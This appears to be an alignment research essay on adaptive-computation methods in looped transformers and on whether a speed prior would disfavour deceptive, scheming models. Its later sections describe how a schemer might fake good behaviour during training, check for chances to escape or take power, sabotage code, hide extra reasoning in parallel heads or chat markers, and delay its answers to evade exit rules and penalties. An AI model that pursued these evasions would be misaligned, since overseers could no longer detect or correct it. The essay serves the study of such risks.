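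Graves also tried charging for the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as a probability of stopping. The networks learned to keep this number low while still running many steps. Suppose the halting value is 0.98 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 to 9, and 1 at step 10. The running total doesn't reach 0.99 until step 10, but the expected number of steps is only

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

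The networks used ten steps while being penalized for about one, because they made the tenth output large enough to dominate the average despite its weight of just 0.02.

### PonderNet and the Universal Transformer

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, avoid ACT's biased gradient by making the decision to stop random. The halting value λ(n) is now the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already, so the overall probability of stopping there is

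p(n) = λ(n) · (1 − λ(1)) · … · (1 − λ(n−1))

With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 again, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.3 and at step 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If three steps is the limit, the remaining 0.35 goes to step 3. The training loss scores the prediction at every step separately:

loss = Σ p(n) · loss(n) + β · KL(p‖g)

Here g is a geometric prior, a fixed distribution in which the chance of stopping at each step is always the same number, λp. The average number of steps under this prior is 1/λp. If there is no upper limit on the steps, we can write the KL term as

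KL(p‖g) = (average steps − 1) · log( 1/(1 − λp) ) − entropy of p + log(1/λp)

PonderNet penalizes each extra step by a constant amount, but it also rewards the network for spreading its stopping probability over many steps. With λp = 0.2, each extra step adds 0.22 nats to the penalty before multiplying by β. A network that always stops after one step still gets a penalty of 1.61 nats, while one that matches the prior and averages five steps gets none. This is deliberate, as Banino and colleagues doubt that using as few steps as possible is always a good goal.

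On parity, a network whose prior favoured ten steps learned to use about three. The KL term was pulling it toward ten, so something else must have caused the reduction. Banino and colleagues see it as a natural form of Occam's razor. The cause may be more ordinary, because the prediction loss favours stopping at whichever steps have the best predictions and, with β at only 0.01, could easily outweigh the prior.

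PonderNet failed on parity only when the prior averaged about one step. ACT succeeded with only a few of the 20 computation penalties tested, all 0.02 or lower. Graves had reported low average errors in that range. The two studies used different learning rates and step limits, so ACT may also be sensitive to settings other than the penalty.

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same transformer layer repeatedly and uses ACT to decide when to stop. Banino and colleagues used PonderNet's halting method in the same architecture and compared the two versions on bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks. Both solved all 20, but the ACT version took 10,161 steps and the PonderNet version took 1,658. Banino and colleagues tuned their own model and took the ACT version's error rates from the original paper, so some of the gap may come from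 tuning.

### Budgets that training can't lower

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) sets a fixed limit on computation instead of penalizing it during training. At each layer that uses the method, a small router scores the tokens, and only the k highest-scoring ones go through attention and the MLP. The others skip the layer. The developers choose k before training. If k is 250 in a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the layer processes 250 tokens however difficult the text is.

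Training can change which tokens get the computation, but not how many. The loss therefore can't push the model to use less computation, and a hard text gets no more than an easy one of the same length. The advantage is that the total amount of computation is known in advance. The models performed as well as ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation, and some could generate text more than 50% faster.

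*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar budget in looped models. With three loops, every token goes through the first, two thirds go through the second, and one third go through the third, so the average is always two loops per token. Picking the top third requires comparing each token with later ones, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text, so the method needs an extra router or loss to predict which tokens would be picked. In another version, the router assigns each token a number of loops at the start, and an added loss encourages the model to use all three depths about equally.

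Fixed looping led to a higher loss in these experiments. With the same training computation and 20 billion tokens of text, an ordinary model with 315 million parameters reached a loss of 2.782, while a model that ran 118 million parameters in three loops reached 2.847. Bae and colleagues report that models with the router reached lower perplexity than ordinary models at equal training computation. But the routed models need less computation per token, so they saw more text, which may explain part of their advantage.

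### Ouro's gate has no price at first

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that can run their layers up to four times. After each loop, a gate outputs a probability of stopping, as in PonderNet.

Zhu and colleagues explain that if the loss contains only the prediction error, the gate ends up putting nearly all its weight on the fourth and last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which increases their weight again. A model that can vary its number of steps therefore learns to use the maximum when the loss doesn't penalize extra steps, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for less computation.

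To prevent the collapse, they add a KL term with a uniform prior, which treats all four loops alike:

KL(p‖uniform) = log 4 − entropy of p

This formula no longer penalizes each step and only rewards spreading the stopping probability across steps. Zhu and colleagues also tested geometric priors in a model with 776 million parameters, changing only the prior. Training loss was higher when the prior favored early stopping more strongly. They also report that the uniform prior gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

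A price comes in only at a second stage, when they freeze the language model and train the gate alone. If an extra loop lowers the loss on a token by I, the gate's target probability of continuing is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(I − 0.005)))

The 0.005 acts as a penalty for running another loop. But the formula doesn't let *I* go below zero, so even a loop with no benefit has a target continuation probability of 0.44, and the gate never learns to stop with a probability above 0.56. Because the language model is frozen, the penalty can change when the model stops but not how it computes.

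On MMLU, the gate's second training stage raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. The 1.4B model scores 60.4% when every question gets two loops and 66.7% when every question gets three. Assigning a random half of the questions two loops and the rest three would therefore yield about 63.6%, almost as high as with the gate before its second stage.

### Do harder tokens get more steps?

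In the released Ouro models, the number of loops varies little from token to token. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all tokens stopped after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and almost none stopped after one. Most tokens stopped at the same loop as the previous token.

They blame the fact that Ouro applies its prior to each token separately. Suppose the gate puts all its probability on a single stopping point for each of four tokens, which stop after one, two, three and four loops respectively. Each token incurs a penalty of log 4, or 1.39 nats, even though the four stopping points are spread evenly across the loops. The gate can avoid this penalty only by spreading its probability across the loops for every token.

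Mishra and colleagues instead applied the prior to the average distribution over a whole batch. That average is uniform in this example, so it incurs no penalty. In models with 160 million parameters, this method produced confident decisions and a real mixture of depths. In the few texts they inspected, processing stopped early for commas and spaces.

These small models could also collapse in the opposite direction to the one Zhu and colleagues describe. When β was 0.1 from the start, only the first loop changed the state much, so the team had to introduce the prior gradually. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that PonderNet-style training on binary addition also tended to collapse to a nearly fixed stopping point, and that the outcome depended on the order of the training data.

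Many tokens may not need the extra loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compared eight looped models, and in most of them the large majority of generated tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop. But on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a version of Ouro-1.4B trained for reasoning scores 2% with one loop, 60% with two and 72% with four. The tokens that change after the first loop must matter a great deal, although some of the drop may occur because running only one loop also removes the deeper states that later tokens would normally attend to.

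A model can run more steps on hard inputs without a training penalty on computation, or even a trained gate. The recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025 stops looping when the KL divergence between its predictions after two successive loops falls below 0.0005. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) tested a rule of this kind on Ouro-1.4B and found that it saved about as many loops as a specially trained classifier. Whether the classifier beat Ouro's own gate depended on how Pagadala chose the stopping thresholds.

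*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared Ouro's gate with the best of several simple rules in each of twelve cases, covering two models on six benchmarks. The simple rule was more accurate in five cases and used fewer loops in seven. Many of the differences in accuracy were small.

### What a strong charge changes

In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) report the closest thing to a controlled test in language models. They trained models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and up to eight loops, using a geometric prior with a mean of about three loops.

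One set of models averaged the states from all eight loops to make predictions, much as ACT does. Their gates predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops per token, but the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. The standard rule stops a token only when its total stopping probability reaches 90%. If the gate gives 18% to the last loop, the total is only 82% after seven, so the token runs all eight loops even if its predicted average is low. As with Graves's expected-step penalty, training penalized the predicted number of loops, which could be low while the actual number stayed high.

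Scoring each loop's prediction separately, as PonderNet does, wasn't enough to fix this. With β at 0.01, the predicted number of loops rose well above three during training. Tokens ran more than six loops even under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative stopping probability reached 5%. The prediction loss favored more computation, and the penalty was too weak to offset it.

With β at 0.1, tokens ran about three loops when the rule stopped them at 30%. In the 370-million-parameter model, the stronger prior also cut the loss after a single loop from 1.43 to 1.16 bits per byte of text. The same change in β made almost no difference to the models that averaged their states. So charging for computation moved useful predictions into earlier loops, but only when the loss also scored those loops directly.

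How much of this comes from the price itself? Popescu and colleagues removed the gate and its penalty altogether and simply fixed how much each loop's prediction counted in the loss. They trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. After training, the models stopped once their top answer was far enough ahead of the second. These were the average numbers of loops they needed to reach a given accuracy:

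| Training | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Fixed weights favouring early loops | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Simple gate, prior favouring early loops | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Larger gate, prior favouring early loops | 3.58 | Not reached |

Training did not penalize the models with fixed weights for extra loops, yet they gave correct answers earlier than the models with trained gates. The models also stayed uncertain about harder expressions for more loops, so stopping at a set level of confidence gave those expressions more computation.

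The gates sent harder expressions to later loops, but the answers from those loops were less accurate. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a new gate for it, the results didn't improve, although a new gate on a frozen fixed-weight model worked well. The problem was therefore in the states the model had learned to compute, not in the choice of when to stop.

In PonderNet-style training, a strong penalty on computation probably works much like the fixed weights. It shifts stopping probability to the early loops, which makes their predictions count for more in the loss. The intermediate losses used for early exit also give early predictions more weight. Graves's addition networks remain the clearer case of a penalty selecting an efficient solution, because each loss there applied to the network's combined output and accuracy was perfect at every penalty strength.

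Ordinary training doesn't penalize computation or otherwise encourage a model to make its early predictions usable. Mishra and colleagues saw the result in Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a looped model built to run exactly two loops, with no way to stop early. When they ran only one loop, the model produced degenerate text and its scores fell to zero.

### The cost at equal computation

Stopping tokens at different loops can work better than giving every token the same number of loops, but only if stopping early actually saves computation. Pagadala points out that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token before choosing which loop's prediction to use. The later loops have to run because later tokens need the keys and values those loops produce.

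Mishra and colleagues let tokens stop for real by reusing the keys and values from the last loop they ran. Averaged over four tests of reasoning, maths and general knowledge, Ouro-1.4B scored as follows:

| Method | Average loops | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two loops for every token | 2.00 | 35.8% |
| Gate decides | 2.63 | 58.0% |
| Three loops for every token | 3.00 | 60.5% |
| Gate decides | 3.21 | 62.4% |
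| Four loops for every token | 4.00 | 64.2% |

Linear interpolation between the scores for two and three loops gives about 51% at 2.63 loops, so the gate did noticeably better. Even modest differences in loop count between tokens can help when two loops are too few for some of them.

The models that Wu and colleagues trained with a strong prior benefited less. At about three loops per token, they beat models without a gate by roughly 0.02 bits per byte. To test whether the gate chose the right tokens, the researchers kept the same numbers of loops but assigned them to tokens at random. Random assignment removed about two fifths of the lead in the smallest model. The rest came from the model's better predictions at shallow depths.

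That lead nearly vanished when the models generated 32 texts at once. A batch must run until its slowest token stops, which took 4.4 to 4.7 loops, and ungated models given the same number of loops did almost as well. The gated model with 370 million parameters ran about 1.6 times as fast as one using all eight loops, not the 2.3 times its average loop count would allow.

AdaPonderLM, another looped model from 2026, is trained with a direct penalty on steps. Wu and colleagues report that it saves about a tenth of its loops with similar perplexity. In their own experiments, a model trained to run exactly three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight. The gated models never beat a model trained for a fixed number of loops close to the gated models' average.

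## Would a pull toward early answers be a speed prior, and would it penalise deception?

In an ordinary transformer, a pull toward early answers would not be a speed prior, because the model runs the same layers however early its answers settle. It could hinder deceptive reasoning only where that reasoning has to finish before the answer settles. A penalty on the number of steps a model runs is closer to a speed prior, and would probably disfavour deception, but perhaps only very slightly.

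### Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

The term "speed prior" comes from the theory of prediction, where a prior is the probability each hypothesis has before any data arrive. In the 1960s, Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything a computer program could output. A program of n bits has a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight doesn't depend on how long the program runs, and no computer can calculate this prior exactly. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a computable alternative that gives less probability to outputs that take long to produce.

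Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, to within a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a string x the probability

S(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

The sum runs over every program p that outputs x, where |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. They also study a variant with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|).

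Even a formal speed prior can prefer the slower of two programs. Suppose two programs output the same data, but one is 20 bits long and takes a million steps, while the other is 30 bits long and takes 100 steps. Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter program by about 1,000 to 1. The variant favours the faster one by about 10 to 1. Schmidhuber's own prior favours the shorter one by roughly 100 to 1, because it penalises one extra bit as much as a fourfold increase in running time.

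Filan and colleagues call both of these speed priors because they share two properties. First, the combined probability of the strings that no program can output within t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Second, as a sequence gets longer, programs much slower than the fastest one contribute a vanishing share of its probability.

Alignment researchers use "speed prior" more loosely, for almost any preference for less computation. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) applies it to a class of priors, some defined on programs and others on circuits (networks of logic gates without loops). A prior over programs can't depend on running time alone, because infinitely many programs are equally fast and their equal probabilities couldn't add up to 1. It must also depend on something like program length. Circuit size avoids this problem, because only finitely many circuits have a given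 number of gates.

### Four ways to count computation

Computation has at least four possible measures:

- **Worst-case steps** are the most steps a program takes on any input.
- **Average steps** are the mean over some set of inputs.
- **Circuit size** is the total number of gates.
- **Circuit depth** is the longest chain of gates from input to output.

Two computations can have the same size but different depths. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order. If we add them one at a time, the additions form a chain seven steps long, but if we add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs until one number is left, the longest chain is only three steps. A penalty on depth would favour adding in pairs, while a penalty on size would be the same for both methods.

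The difference between the worst case and the average matters more for deception. Take two invented programs that do equally well on four tasks. The second also spends three steps on plans of its own whenever the task leaves it time:

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Deceptive | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |

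A prior based on the worst case ranks these programs equally, because the hardest task sets the limit and the deceptive program can scheme on the other three without exceeding it. A prior based on the average favours the honest program.

Developers already set a worst-case limit on computation time when they choose the number of layers. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) therefore describes the speed bias of ordinary machine learning as "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". Any program that fits under the cap is not penalised for the time it uses.

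### What each mechanism would save

In a standard transformer, the architecture fixes all four costs, so a speed prior can't choose between two models of the same size.

We could instead count only the computation the output needs, meaning the smallest or shallowest circuit that would give the same answers. On this count, two models of the same size can differ. The mechanisms discussed so far compare as follows:

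| Mechanism | Computation the model runs | Computation the output needs |
|---|---|---|
| Short gradient paths | Same | Unclear |
| Minimal depth | Same | Less in some small image classifiers |
| Weak late layers | Same | Perhaps less depth, but the same size |
| Early exit | Lower average, same worst case | Same, unless training changes too |
| Ponder cost | Lower average, if it charges for steps actually run | Can be less |

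Short gradient paths concern only the training signal, and the forward pass still goes through every block.

Minimal depth is the best candidate for a speed prior among the effects that arise without an explicit penalty. If a 20-layer classifier has already sorted its images into classes by layer 8, a much shallower network might do the same job. But the evidence for this effect comes only from networks without skip connections.

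Size and depth need separate treatment, as weak late layers show. If 40 late layers each adjusted the scores without using one another's results, we could replace them with one layer 40 times as wide. The chain would be 39 layers shorter, but the amount of work would be the same. Such a model would count as shallow under a depth prior but no smaller under a size prior. Real late layers aren't fully independent, so the reduction in depth would be smaller.

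Early exit reduces the average number of steps, but adding an exit rule to a finished model doesn't change what training selected. Losses at intermediate layers do affect what training selects, because they reward good early predictions, but they don't penalise the use of later layers. Of the mechanisms in the table, only a ponder cost makes a solution with fewer steps score better in training.

Settling early without an exit saves nothing on any of these counts. If a 32-layer model settled its answers at layer 16 instead of layer 24, it would have 16 layers left over instead of 8. Those layers couldn't change the settled answer, but they would be free for other uses, and later tokens could attend to their results in higher layers.

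Weight decay penalises circuits the model doesn't need, but the penalty depends on the size of their weights, not on how often or how long the model uses them. It also wouldn't remove reasoning that the loss depends on. If a model behaves well because it has worked out that good behaviour will bring it power later, training will preserve that reasoning along with the behaviour.

### The case that a depth bias already exists

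Some people in alignment discussions argue that ordinary training already biases networks toward minimal depth. They cite Galanti and colleagues on classifiers that seem to ignore their extra layers, Huh and colleagues on the preference of deep networks for low rank, and Veit and colleagues on short paths in residual networks. They suggest that finding the mechanism behind this bias would be the most direct way to adjust how strongly a network favours speed.

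Multiplying many matrices in a row lowers the rank, so on this view a function that needs many independent directions has to use shallow circuits, which have few multiplications. Even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, then counts as complex because it has to preserve every direction.

This is a reasonable argument for plain networks, but with skip connections the identity function carries no penalty at any depth. The three findings also concern different quantities: the layer where classes separate, the rank of what the network represents, and the length of gradient paths. A network could have any one of these properties without the others, so the findings shouldn't be counted as three measurements of one bias.

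If language models did have such a bias, it would favour less depth, but a wide model could still do a lot of unnecessary work in parallel.

### Why deception should take extra steps

The hope that a speed prior would discourage deception rests on a comparison between models that behave equally well in training for different reasons. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes three kinds. The first has the developers' goal built in and acts on it directly. The second has a pointer to that goal, such as "whatever my instructions mean", and works out what the pointer refers to. The third, the deceptive model, has an unrelated goal and reasons that it should pursue the developers' goal so that it can pursue its own later.

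The deceptive model need not be harder to specify. It can derive the developers' goal while it runs, so that goal is held in activations rather than weights, and its own goal can be very simple. Hubinger argues that a preference for simple models would therefore favour deception. A preference for fast models would disfavour it, because the deceptive model has to take at least a couple of extra steps before it can start on the task.

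Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts. The model has to decide that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check whether it is time to escape or take power. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for instance by putting hidden weaknesses into code, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

The first part probably takes little computation for a capable model. Checking for opportunities is harder if developers set traps, since a model that acts too early reveals itself. The model also has to keep checking as its situation changes. Sabotage takes the most computation because it requires a consistent cover story, but a schemer can choose not to sabotage anything. The schemer that uses the least computation therefore acts like an honest model until an obvious opportunity appears.

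A related argument concerns a reporter trained to answer questions about what a powerful model knows. An honest reporter looks up the answer in the model's internal state, while a misleading one works out what a human would believe and says that. *Musings on the Speed Prior* discusses the hope that the misleading method takes more computation, because it has to simulate a person's reasoning for every question. Hubinger is sceptical, since the honest reporter may need a much longer description to translate the model's concepts into human ones. The honest lookup could also be slow because the model knows so much.

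### How large is the charge?

Carlsmith gives a rough estimate for an imagined model with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer takes ten steps to decide to behave well, and can't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. In return, the schemer can have a simpler goal, which takes fewer parameters to represent. Carlsmith guesses that a concept like "honesty" takes up at most 0.0001% of a large model's parameters. This is a much smaller share than the extra reasoning uses, and Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

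Current models have around a tenth as many layers. If each layer still provides ten steps, the same decision would take about 1% of the forward pass.

But the comparison depends on how much weight steps get relative to parameters. In the variant prior of Filan and colleagues, a program that takes 0.1% more time loses 0.1% of its weight, the same as adding about 0.0014 bits to its length. If the deceptive program took 0.1% more time but were one bit shorter, the saving would be almost 700 times as large as the time penalty. Schmidhuber's original prior would favour the deceptive program even more strongly. So a formal speed prior might do almost nothing against a schemer that reasons efficiently, even though it penalises programs that are thousands of times slower.

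A ponder cost adds a penalty proportional to the number of steps, so it avoids this conversion to bits. Suppose each extra loop adds 0.01 to the loss. If a model needs one extra loop on every token to sustain its deception, its average loss per token rises by 0.01, which is enough to matter. If it needs the extra loop on only one token in a thousand, the average rises by 0.00001. The penalty therefore mostly removes schemers that deliberate all the time. A loop also contains many layers, so a few extra steps of reasoning may fit into a loop the model would have run anyway.

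Carlsmith also points out that such small differences matter only if training is sensitive to them. A saving of 0.1% could be swamped by accidents such as how early the developers stop training. He thinks the speed penalty for deception is probably larger than the simplicity benefit, but that both could be too small to affect the result. Hubinger makes a similar argument but expects training to favour deception by default, because he thinks simplicity will matter more than speed.

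### A prior or a pressure on performance?

A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks whether speed belongs among the priors, since training may select against slow ways of thinking only when their slowness lowers reward.

This describes ordinary transformers well. Extra reasoning doesn't make the forward pass longer, but it can take capacity away from the prediction. How strongly training selects against extra reasoning depends on how scarce capacity is. Ten wasted steps would make predictions much worse in a model that has barely enough layers for its task, but might have no effect in a model with layers to spare.

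A pull toward early answers could reduce the capacity available for reasoning within a forward pass. If the answer had to be ready by layer 16, any reasoning that determines it would have to fit into those 16 layers. An honest model would be under the same constraint, so the pull would lower performance on hard problems before it reliably excluded schemers. It also wouldn't restrict reasoning spread over many tokens, because a model that writes out its thoughts can reach an answer early in every forward pass and still think for thousands of passes.

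Some of the measures Carlsmith lists act on this larger budget. Developers could put models under time pressure, limit their total computation, or make them plan in text people can read. Better traps would also help, because a schemer would need more reasoning to recognise them. Carlsmith notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

### Reasoning in memory or in parallel

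A schemer might not need to repeat its reasoning. If a model has memory, it can work out once that it should behave well and store the conclusion. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the only extra computation after that is looking the conclusion up.

Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion takes up space much as a goal does, which reduces the advantage of having a simple goal. Training might also preserve the conclusion "do well in training" and discard the goal that led to it, since only the conclusion affects behaviour. The model would then no longer be a schemer. The result of checking for opportunities is harder to store, because the right answer changes.

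Parallel computation is the more serious problem for a penalty on depth. A transformer layer has many heads and thousands of neurons working in parallel, so a model could use some to reason about its situation and others to do the task. This would not increase circuit depth unless the work on the task needed the result before it could continue. Circuit size would include the extra work, but a model of fixed size does the same total amount of computation whichever solution it learns.

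Models can also start preparing a lie at tokens before the answer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after telling it to lie about the capital of Australia. Chat formats insert a few markers without content between the question and the answer, and the middle layers already showed partly formed lies at these markers. The model has to process the markers anyway, so preparing the lie there took no extra forward passes. This is one example of a lie on request, which is much simpler than scheming, but it shows that measuring depth only at the answer token can miss relevant work.

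### The fastest solution might be a search

Even a perfect speed prior might select a deceptive program. Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own goal. Intuitively it couldn't, because removing the daemon would make the circuit smaller.

Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit that solves a task could be deceptive. Suppose a system has to solve many kinds of problem, such as classifying pictures according to examples it has just received. Storing every solution would take an enormous circuit, so the smallest one might instead contain a learning procedure that searches for a suitable program and then runs it. A fast search looks for programs that are easy to find, which are likely to be simple but not especially fast. If simple programs tend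 to be deceptive, the search may find a deceptive one.

The formal argument has three steps:

1. Take a set of tasks whose smallest solution works by searching for a policy, and assume that the search finds a deceptive policy for at least one of them.
2. Combine the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random.
3. The smallest circuit for the combined task has to meet the same requirement as before, so it is the same circuit, and it behaves deceptively on at least one input.

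The conclusion follows, but the first step already assumes most of it. A commenter on the post observed that the proof never uses any property of deception, or even the fact that the circuit searches. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves, but it does not show that such a set exists.

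Another commenter doubted that it does. We use machine learning to recognise pictures because we don't know how to write the program ourselves. If we had that program, running it would be faster than learning it again each time. A prior that removes unnecessary computation should therefore remove the search and keep only its result.

Hubinger replied that this fails when there are too many possible problems. Nobody could store the lowest point of every convex function, for example, so a general method such as gradient descent would be hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a table of answers wouldn't work, but still expected good direct rules to be faster than a general search for most structured problems.

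For current transformers, the objection seems stronger for a single forward pass than for long written reasoning. A pass through 32 or 80 layers leaves little room to propose and test many programs one after another. A model that writes thousands of tokens has more room, which a penalty on depth wouldn't limit.

The underlying difficulty is that a speed prior on the whole system doesn't make the system apply the same prior in its own searches. Hubinger calls this "forwarding the guarantee". *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that a simplicity prior may have the same problem, because the simplest search procedure needn't look for programs that are simple in the same sense.

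Training also doesn't necessarily find the smallest circuit. Christiano notes that a daemon might be obfuscated, meaning so mixed up with useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate the two. Gradient descent might then have no practical way to reach a smaller honest circuit, even if one exists.

### Delaying the answer to gain time

If a model stops computing once its answer has settled, it can use more layers by keeping the answer unsettled. Suppose an early-exit rule stops the pass once the top token leads the second by 0.8. A model that held the lead at 0.7 until the last layer would always run every layer. It could do this by leaving out one necessary detail until the rest of the computation was finished.

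This concern applies to models that are already deceptive and can influence their own exit rule. Penalising each extra step during training would discourage the delay, but the penalty ends with training, so a schemer would have a reason to wait until then. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of steps or by using a separate model to set it, although a fixed number again gives an easy task as much time as a hard one.

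Networks can also avoid a penalty on computation without any deceptive aim. Some did in experiments by Graves and by Wu, Heo and Tan, where the penalty counted fewer steps than the networks ran. Developers would have to fix this undercounting before anyone could rely on a ponder cost for safety.

### Does speed hurt generalisation?

An extreme preference for speed favours memorising answers over learning a rule. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a program that predicts how balls bounce around in a box. If balls collide only with close neighbours in the training data, the fastest program checks only neighbouring pairs, and it fails once the balls mix. A simple program that checks every pair takes longer but keeps working. Hubinger replies that more varied training data, in which the balls mix enough, would remove the shortcut.

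How much a preference for speed favours memorisation depends on how speed is measured. One commenter on the same post pointed out that even a lookup table has some depth: with about a million entries, it needs a chain of roughly 20 two-way switches to find the right one. Telling whether a number is odd by reading its last bit takes a much shallower circuit. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks need far deeper circuits than that, so the table would usually be faster. The commenter proposed counting the length of wires in a three-dimensional circuit, which would make very large tables slow.

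Formal speed priors have less of this problem because they also penalise length. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. A pure lookup table would have to grow with the sequence, so its prior weight would quickly shrink. But the predictor is far too slow to use, because calculating the prior can take doubly exponential time.

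For neural networks, Hubinger's main evidence comes from double descent. As models get larger, their error on new data can fall, then rise until they are just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. A speed prior might favour the smallest model that fits the training data perfectly, which is almost the worst point on this curve. Hubinger concludes that developers will avoid strong speed biases because such biases make models less competitive.

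The evidence is weaker if speed is measured by depth. A commenter noted that double-descent experiments usually vary width, which hardly changes how many steps a network takes in sequence. Hubinger also grants that models with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well, so penalising depth might barely reduce performance. Carlsmith mentions another limitation, raised by Rohin Shah, that current large models don't fit their training data perfectly.

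A penalty on depth may therefore reduce performance less than any other speed penalty. But a schemer could also avoid it most easily, by reasoning in parallel. A penalty on total computation would count that reasoning, but would be more likely to reduce performance.
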